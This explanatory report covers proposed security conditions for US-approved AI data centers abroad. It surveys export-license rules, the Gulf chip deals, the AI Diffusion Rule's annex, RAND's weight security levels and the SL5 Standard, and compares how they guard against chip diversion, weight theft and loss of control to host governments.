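# Security conditions proposed for US-approved AI data centers abroad

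## What the United States approves, and what could be stolen or misused

The United States controls exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Shipping them to a data center in the Persian Gulf, or in many other parts of the world, generally requires an export license from the US Commerce Department. The US government attaches security terms to its approvals but has published few of them. Think tanks, researchers and companies have therefore proposed their own conditions that a foreign site should have to meet before housing American chips and the AI models that run on them.

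### What a data center holds, and why companies build abroad

An AI data center is a very large hall of computers with its own large supply of power and cooling. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were first designed for digital images and now do the calculations behind large AI models, according to Soliman (2026) in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*. Other valuables on site include proprietary software, training data and model weights, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, point out that training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, while the finished weights take up only a few terabytes and would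 fit on a portable drive. A site that serves the public also handles the questions, documents and records that customers send to the model.

Electricity is the usual reason for building abroad. In parts of the United States a new site waits years for a grid connection, and some counties have stopped approving data centers. But Brookings notes that the United States still connects new sites faster than most of the world, so power is only part of the explanation. Patel and colleagues argue that the projects of 2025 and 2026 are too large for even the richest cloud companies to fund alone, and that Gulf investors can supply capital cheaply. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds lighter regulation as a reason.

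Developers can train a model almost anywhere, but inference, the work of answering users' queries, is faster when the machines are near the users. Both require the model's weights on site, so even a data center that only runs inference holds weights worth stealing.

### How an export license reaches a foreign building

American export law continues to apply to advanced AI chips after they are delivered abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, claims authority over these chips wherever they are made if their production has a sufficient link to the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The license requirement covers the first export, any later shipment to another country, and any transfer to a new user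 inside the same country. An operator in Abu Dhabi would normally need American permission to pass its chips to a neighbor, even years after delivery.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also attach conditions to its approval. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved some chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments at half the volume of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The receiving company must also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who is using its machines, and must prevent unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely.

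The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came under these controls in 2023. Washington had restricted chip sales to China a year earlier and then extended the restriction to countries through which Chinese buyers might get chips, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). The license requirement for the UAE still stands, but with large exemptions. A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts the Emirati government, eight named American companies, and the Emirati AI company G42 with its cloud unit Core42. The exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. Instead of licensing each purchase by those on the list, Washington now relies on its power to change the list and on separate controls over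 who uses the chips and for what.

Once the chips are running, the United States' strongest leverage is its ability to withhold the next shipment. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written in the weeks after the deals, says the United States could limit or withdraw licenses if a Gulf state broke the terms. The Gulf states could respond, for example, by freezing payments, going back to Chinese suppliers, or trying to seize the chips. The more chips a host already has, the less it is hurt by a refusal to send more, at least until the hardware ages. This is a reason to settle security terms before delivery.

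### The Gulf announcements of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus would cover 10 square miles and have a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. The campus would provide computing power to US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers.

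The chip numbers come from anonymous sources. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the country. Hawkins and colleagues reported the same split. They estimated that G42's share over the life of the deal would be equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. They put this at about four times what G42 could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 export scheme that the Trump administration was about to drop. Both reports warned that the terms could change.

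Lennart Heim, a RAND Corporation researcher, estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. That allows 2 kilowatts per chip, and the chips would take up five years of the reported quota. The world's largest AI cluster at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips. Saudi Arabia's plans were smaller. Its new state company, Humain, initially ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips and aimed for about 1 gigawatt over five years.

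Actual volumes have so far been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each for G42 and Humain, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). By May 2026 a first batch had reached the Emirates. UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the campus capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts, while The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts it at 200. After Iranian strikes on the Gulf, Emirati officials began planning to spread the later phases over several locations, although G42 maintains that work is progressing as planned. If they do, security terms written for one campus would have to hold at each new site, with its own guards, staff and inspections.

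Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees" in May 2025 and said American companies would operate the data centers. The joint announcement covered chip diversion and checks on customers, but not model weights. Just Security listed the questions that remained open: what information Washington would receive, which physical and cyber protections it would demand, who could use the machines remotely, and what penalties would follow a breach.

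### Four fears

**Chips could be removed from a data center and diverted to China.** David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought this risk was easy to handle because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and an inspector can count the racks. Patel and colleagues also think the risk is exaggerated in the UAE, since American companies would run or rent most of the machines. But Brookings describes single H100 and H200 chips as portable enough to smuggle, so the argument about size depends on the product. An inspector with a right of entry and a list of serial numbers would address the risk. Software that reports a chip's location is a weak substitute, because someone with physical access can fake the report.

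**Remote use by barred customers.** A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet, and an inspector checking that the chips are still in place would not detect this. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports on Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms. Policy on remote access was narrow for a long time. Covington explains that under guidance from May 2025, a license requirement could apply to training for Chinese companies when the parties knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

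In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further, issuing a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

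The remedy is to check customers and keep records of what they rent, but such checks can fail. Patel and colleagues write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips on orders from Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company.

**Theft of weights.** The thief could be the host state, the company that runs the site, a third country's intelligence service, or a bribed employee. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so counting racks or checking the customer list would not reveal the theft. Patel and colleagues propose four layers of defense: ordinary cybersecurity at the level of the best American operators, hardware that isolates the weights and limits how fast data can flow out, physical surveillance, and background checks on staff. They expect each layer to have flaws and rely on the other layers to stop an attack that gets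 through it.

**Loss of control to the host government.** A host government could use its laws to order a company to disclose data or change its operations. Brookings observes that even close allies have legal powers that do not always fit American interests. In a crisis, the government could take over the site. Just Security was most concerned about an arrangement in which G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies rented portions of it. G42 has close ties to the state, as its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. One possible legal safeguard is a "digital embassy", where a foreign government's or company's data is governed by its own national law wherever the machines are located. Practical safeguards include having American operators on site and keeping cryptographic keys outside the country.

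Data centers can also be attacked from the air, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Concrete and air defenses may help, but as Brookings points out, no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

### Five conditions and three grades

Five security conditions recur in the proposals and make it possible to compare them.

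- **Weight security level.** This sets how capable a thief the protection must withstand, usually on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. Safe makers do something similar when they rate a safe by the tools and minutes a burglar would need.
- **Enclaves.** An enclave is hardware that keeps data and code encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read them. A photo booth in a shopping mall works a little like this: the mall supplies the floor and the electricity but does not see behind the curtain.
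- **US-held keys.** The weights are in encrypted form on the foreign site, and an American party decides when to release the keys that unlock them. A storage company can keep a locked trunk for years without being able to open it if the customer took the key home.
- **Audit rights.** Someone independent of the operator may enter, count chips and read records, ideally without warning. Restaurants live with the same arrangement when a health inspector can turn up during lunch.
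- **Staffing rules.** These govern who may work at the site or manage its systems, and what screening they must pass. Airports apply such rules to anyone who works beyond the security gate.

No single condition covers all four fears. In the table, "partly" means that a condition makes the harm harder to cause or easier to notice but does not prevent it.

| Condition | Chips diverted | Barred remote users | Weights stolen | Host takes control |
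|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Enclaves | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| US-held keys | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Audit rights | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Staffing rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

If the decryption keys were kept in the United States, a hostile government that seized a site could not use the encrypted weights stored there. It would still have the chips and could run other models on them, including the many that anyone can download. Enclaves can also make customer checks harder, because hardware that stops an operator from reading a renter's work also hides what a barred renter is doing. A site with strong enclaves therefore needs better records of who its customers are.

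Proposals also differ in how firmly they set a condition. A condition is *required* if the proposal makes it mandatory for the site, and *suggested* if the proposal presents it as an option. A proposal is *silent* on a condition it does not mention. The four layers that Patel and colleagues describe, for example, include enclaves, inspections and staff screening but are silent on who holds the keys. A silent proposal does not necessarily oppose the condition, since its author may have been concerned with a different risk. A condition that a think tank's paper requires does not bind anyone until a government writes it into a rule, a license or a contract.

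## The US data center rules of 2024 and 2025

The most detailed security terms the US government has published for foreign AI data centers are in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations, an annex to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the annex, but several later proposals use it as a starting point, including one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

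### The October 2024 program

Until October 2024, the validated end user (VEU) program covered only companies in China and India. BIS then opened it to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Once BIS had approved an operator, suppliers could ship to it without applying for a license each time.

BIS set security conditions case by case rather than applying a single standard. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), applicants submitted their own plans for cybersecurity, staff access, suppliers and incident response, along with a list of current and potential customers. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application, and the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. BIS then sent the operator a letter with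 conditions "tailored to the national security and foreign policy risks presented". These could include physical protection, inspections by US officials, and a ban on access for anyone working for a blacklisted organization. Because the conditions were in individual letters, outsiders could not tell which ones applied to a particular site.

Approved operators had to report twice a year on their chips, how they were using the computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. BIS expected about ten applications. No data center was on the public list when the program began, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

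### Universal and national operators

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with large exceptions. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, needed little more than a signed certification to buy chips for use in those countries. China and the other embargoed countries stayed almost completely shut out. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy limited quantities.

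BIS also split the data center program in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become *universal* operators, and a single approval would let them build anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from the middle group could become *national* operators and needed a separate approval for each country. In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft could have used the universal route, while G42 would have needed national status. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that ran the machines needed its own approval.

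Universal operators got better terms than national ones. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would generally decide on universal operators' applications within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond those in the annex, while a national applicant could face extra requirements depending on its location. The text is inconsistent about the host government's role. In the main regulation, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a national operator, but the annex makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

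### The limits in chips

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. By 2027 a national operator could have up to 5,064,000,000 TPP installed in one country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as 320,000 advanced GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* specifies Nvidia H100s. That is about 15,825 TPP per chip, and dividing the other limits in the timetable by this figure also gives round numbers of chips.

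| Period | National operator's cap in one country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The caps applied to the chips installed at any one time, so an operator could replace chips that broke or that it sold. A newer, faster chip used up more of the cap than an H100. BIS set the caps to keep national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. But the cap applied to each company separately, and one country could have several national operators.

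Universal operators could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company that owns the equivalent of 2 million H100s must keep at least 1 million in the United States. It can put up to 500,000 (25 percent) in the middle group of countries, but no more than 140,000 in any one of them, such as the UAE. To place all 500,000, it would have to build in at least four of these countries.

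A draft agreement that Reuters described in May 2025 would have let American companies install 400,000 chips a year in the UAE. Under the 7 percent limit, those companies would have needed a combined total of about 5.7 million comparable chips worldwide to install even one year's quota.

Buyers without approved status shared a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government could double its country's quota by giving the US government security assurances. A customer could also buy about 1,700 GPUs a year without a license, and these did not count toward the quota.

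### What an approved operator had to do

The annex applies to both kinds of operator. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces its 19 paragraphs, which rely heavily on standards that the US government had written for other purposes:

- NIST 800-53 is a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covering matters from passwords to door locks.
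- FedRAMP High is the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services, meant for its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine more controls from the NIST catalog, including guards around the clock and tests in which someone tries to get into the building.
- FIPS 199 is a federal scheme for rating the harm if information leaks, changes or becomes unavailable. Operators must give advanced model weights the highest rating on all three counts.
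- Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05 is the Pentagon's building standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Only three of its sections apply.
- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is guidance from the National Security Agency on protecting AI systems in use. Operators must also follow related advice from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

An accredited outside assessor must confirm every year that the site meets the NIST requirements. The server area must not have windows. The site needs either a 24-hour roving patrol or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response time. Operators must also be able to detect tampering and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. BIS does not specify what procedures would prevent a host government from seizing the chips with soldiers.

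Operators must have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the building or its systems. People who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country may not enter unescorted. Former employees of ordinary Chinese companies need extra vetting. Operators must also run an insider-threat program to watch for employees who might help an outsider.

These rules mainly address ties to China and the other embargoed countries. They do not require American staff or automatically exclude a former Emirati intelligence officer from a site in Abu Dhabi. Under the ownership rules, which have the same focus, an operator must be free of Chinese control or influence and must report even small Chinese shareholdings, but close ties to its own government do not disqualify it.

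Operators must stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries. They must also plan secure transport with the chip supplier, check the inventory on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. They must dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that others can verify.

**Customers.** An operator must make sure no one uses its chips for Chinese military or intelligence purposes, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. It must keep usage logs and continue to check users. But BIS does not specify what documents a new customer must show or how to trace a shell company's owners.

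The reporting rules also became weaker than they were in October 2024. National operators still had to send BIS a list of customers twice a year, but universal operators did not, and neither had to describe in these reports what each customer was doing. If a Chinese company rented chips from an American cloud provider in the Gulf, BIS would not learn of it from the routine reports and would have to ask for the records.

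Twice a year, operators must report their chips by type and facility. They must keep records for five years and let BIS audit both records and buildings. The main regulation also requires them to accept on-site reviews on request, but there is no minimum number of visits and no explicit right to arrive unannounced.

A national applicant must also explain how it would show that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggests measuring how long the chips take to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply means the responding device is close. The operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the device seem farther away. The test still fails if a different device answers in the chip's place.

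Operators that break the terms can lose their status in one country or worldwide, and BIS can deny them further chips.

### Stored weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced an export control on model weights. It covers closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Closed models less capable than the best published model are exempt, so the control covers fewer models as published ones improve. BIS argued that even one diversion posed an extreme risk because anyone who obtained the weights could keep copying them.

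Under the annex, an operator can store controlled weights in the United States or an allied country. It can store them elsewhere only if a company from one of those countries owns or operates the facility. A building owned by G42 would therefore qualify only if an American or allied company operated it. The facility must also meet the annex's rules on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and staff, even if it is not part of the VEU program. Operators may not train a controlled model outside the United States and its listed allies without permission, but they may run one there and adjust it with limited further training.

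The weights must be stored on dedicated machines that hold no other organization's data. Operators must also examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights and limit the rate at which it sends data to what its legitimate purpose requires. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, operators may offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface.

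This threshold is low. Copying out a 2-terabyte set of weights over six months requires a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second. A chatbot sending each user 200 bytes of text per second would exceed that rate with fewer than 700 simultaneous users. Most commercial services would therefore need the restricted kind of interface. The limit helps protect against theft of the weights over the network, but not against physical theft of a drive that contains them.

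The annex does not mention enclaves or confidential computing, or say who should hold cryptographic keys. The NIST catalog does include controls on encryption and key management, but an operator could satisfy them with keys kept in the same building as the weights. This gives the following grades:

| Condition | Grade | What the rule provides |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Required | FedRAMP High plus special measures for weights, but no level on RAND's scale |
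| Enclaves | Silent | No mention |
| US-held keys | Silent | No mention |
| Audit rights | Required | Yearly outside assessment, and access for BIS to records and buildings |
| Staffing rules | Required | Vetting for ties to embargoed countries, but no requirement for American staff |

The rule protects best against missing chips and outside hackers and least against a host government, because someone who controls the building may be able to read the model weights while the machines are using them.

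### Oracle's objections

In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) attacked the rule shortly before BIS published it. He is an executive vice president at Oracle, which sells cloud services worldwide and would have had to meet the standard to get universal status. Oracle stood to lose money from the rule, but it also knew the costs firsthand because it had already gone through FedRAMP High.

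He objected most to the cost. Thousands of commercial data centers do not meet FedRAMP High and, in his view, have no reason to. He said upgrading them would "fundamentally change the economics of data center deployment around the world". He also thought holding ordinary business data to a standard written for sensitive government data made little sense. He complained that universal status "shackles" companies to BIS "in perpetuity", with continuing reports and audits. He predicted that these requirements would hand most of the world market to Chinese suppliers.

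Glueck preferred a much narrower rule. He argued that data centers large enough to train the most advanced models use so much power that nobody can hide them, so the government should find out who controls those sites and regulate only those sites.

The government's case for the rules rests partly on their exceptions. White House officials said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license, and that companies willing to meet the security terms would benefit from fast, lasting approval. Companies could also apply for ordinary licenses instead. On commercial data, BIS was mainly worried about model weights, which can help with weapons or cyberattacks once someone has copied them and removed the safeguards. It also pointed to Chinese companies that had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The visibility of a large data center does little to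 address either the copying of weights or purchases through subsidiaries.

Glueck's point about cost is harder to answer. The baseline standard applies to all of an approved operator's data centers, including any that only run software for banks or hospitals. BIS could have limited FedRAMP High to buildings that store controlled weights or hold very large numbers of chips. But supervision has to last as long as the chips are valuable to prevent diversion, because an inspection on delivery day would not reveal a sale two years later.

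Glueck also objected to a 60-day deadline in the version he had seen. The published rule gave companies until May 15, 2025, and until January 2026 for the most expensive security measures.

### Legal status

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not remove the text from the regulations, so companies were unsure what to do. A month later, a trade adviser told a BIS advisory committee that she would still advise clients to follow the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights.

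Since 2023, BIS has required a license to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide license system. When BIS stopped enforcing the new system, some exporters wondered whether the old requirement still applied. BIS later confirmed that it did, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

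The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. It found that the announcement was not a final rescission, according to the decision that congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record. But the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the law required Commerce to submit it to Congress, which Commerce had not done.

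The annex was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS has since formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and exempted American companies from new chip controls in five countries. This matches the interim rule of November 19, 2026, best known for its limits on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule restores the earlier license requirements and adds new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

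If the repeal covers everything BIS added in January 2025, the annex is no longer in the code and new applicants again fall under the October 2024 program, with conditions set by individual letter. The US government can still write the annex's terms into a license or an agreement with another government, and some of those terms have survived that way.

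## RAND's security levels and the standards that followed

BIS's annex lists controls but does not state how capable a thief they should stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5, instead starts with what a thief could do and then chooses defenses. Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote it mainly for the security teams of AI developers, not for governments approving foreign sites.

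### Five attackers, five levels

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing a site with soldiers. The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The team generally assigned each defense to the lowest security level at which the attacker could realistically use the method that the defense guards against. Eight methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states.

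| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | Weights only on servers, managed keys, guarded data centers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, dedicated machines, interfaces that make copying hard, background checks |
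| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing, FedRAMP High controls |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if it would hold even after all the others failed.

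SL3 is the first level to address insiders, and it changes how a developer's own staff work. Even researchers with permission to use the weights can no longer read the whole file. They must use an interface that the security team has reviewed, accept a cap on how much data they take out, or work on a computer in a sealed room. RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. The developer or a professional security company must guard the data center, rather than the owner of the building. A site guarded by its host operator would therefore fall short of SL3 unless the operator counted as such a company.

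At SL4, RAND does not rely on software for the most important protections. Confidential computing must keep the decryption key inside the protected hardware, run only audited code, and withstand physical attack. Neither one person nor two people together can reach the machines without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these conditions, although a custom service might.

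RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND also defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attacker, whereas an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attacker.

The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the levels meant to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government that required SL4 at a foreign site would be doing so while experts still dispute what SL4 should include.

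### How fast a model can leave the building

A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights while still letting most answers through, because the weights are very large and most answers are small. A thief could copy 1 terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a model still performs decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, which would shrink a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size. Part of a model may also be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual file size, which reduces the 93 days to about nine.

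The caps that RAND and BIS propose differ widely. The table applies each cap to a 1-terabyte model and to a 100-gigabyte version that a thief might accept instead.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Time to remove 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| BIS annex: threshold of six months for the full weights | 6 months | 18 days |
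| RAND, SL4: about 5 percent of the weights per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND, SL5: 50 gigabytes per month | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's SL4 cap is 40 times stricter than the BIS threshold, above which operators had to use a restricted interface. An SL5 site must keep the SL4 cap on its network connections and also limit what leaves by all routes, including drives and paper documents, to a total of 50 gigabytes. Because the SL5 limit is fixed while the SL4 cap grows with model size, the SL5 limit is the larger of the two for models under 12 terabytes.

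A commercial service would struggle to operate under the SL4 cap. For a 1-terabyte model, 5 percent of its size per year is about 1.6 kilobytes per second. If each chatbot user received 200 bytes per second, a data center protected as a single unit could serve about eight people at a time. RAND offers 5 percent only as an example and calls for more research on the number. Its experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

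### The SL5 Standard

Two years after RAND's report, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned part of its top security level into specifications in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project inside a nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government security specialists took part. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but being listed does not imply endorsement.

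The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. It has 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to the NIST 800-53 catalog that BIS also used. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

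The standard's requirements for buildings adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure. The standard forbids windows unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. The rooms need shielding because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The racks that handle protected models need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of these signals by a factor of 10 billion.

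**Networks.** The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights are kept on a separate network inside a single building, which the standard calls a "Weight Enclave". This is different from the hardware enclave described earlier, which the standard also requires. A hardware device limits how much data can leave the Weight Enclave, but the task force has not yet set the limit. Larger transfers have to go by encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

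AI chips must have a built-in identity, prove to a remote party which firmware they are running (attestation), and block the host computer from reading their memory. They must also encrypt the links between chips and resist physical tampering. Current products do not fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Buyers need to raise these requirements while the chips are still being designed.

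**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Candidates complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and people in the two most sensitive levels also have interviews. Only staff at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months.

The task force acknowledges that a company cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, so effective vetting may require government involvement or new laws. It is also unsure whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, since the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building. The task force also acknowledges gaps in the standards it builds on. For example, the NIST catalog has no direct equivalent for the building requirements, and the rules for intelligence rooms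 require protected cables only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 Standard extends that protection to encrypted traffic from the Weight Enclave.

The SL5 Standard is a poor match for most of the business planned in the Gulf. It is mainly meant for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, which makes the model more valuable inside the company than as a product. A data center that answers queries from the public over the internet cannot be part of a network with no outside connections. The company could run a less sensitive model there, but the standard does not cover how to protect that model.

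### Two surveys of the gaps

Existing standards also disappointed the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The think tank compared widely used security standards, including several from NIST and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a data center that trains advanced models. It found that the standards worked well for ordinary computing but that nobody had designed them for AI training. It identified six gaps:

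- **Internal traffic.** Most security tools watch data entering or leaving a site. During training, huge volumes of data move between the chips, where these tools have few places to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** Administrators control the machines through a separate network, and an intruder there could take over a whole cluster.
- **Hardware and firmware.** Operators must trust many more components, and they buy them from a small number of suppliers with little reason to accept their demands.
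- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from a crash. Each copy is also a portable version of the model that someone could steal.
- **Detection and response.** Monitoring may not keep up with the data, and shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical attacks.** Standards outside classified work rarely include enough protection against leaking signals.

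The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding what AI requires, as the SL5 Task Force does. In the meantime, operators should treat checkpoint storage as highly sensitive, isolate the management network, and vet firmware suppliers. These steps are sensible for any site, but the analysis assumes that one company owns the data center and is its only user, whereas several companies would share the Emirati campus.

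NIST itself has started work on standards for AI data centers in response to the White House's AI Action Plan. The first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), was published on July 27, with comments due by September 25. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI. They likewise conclude that AI data centers lack established standards.

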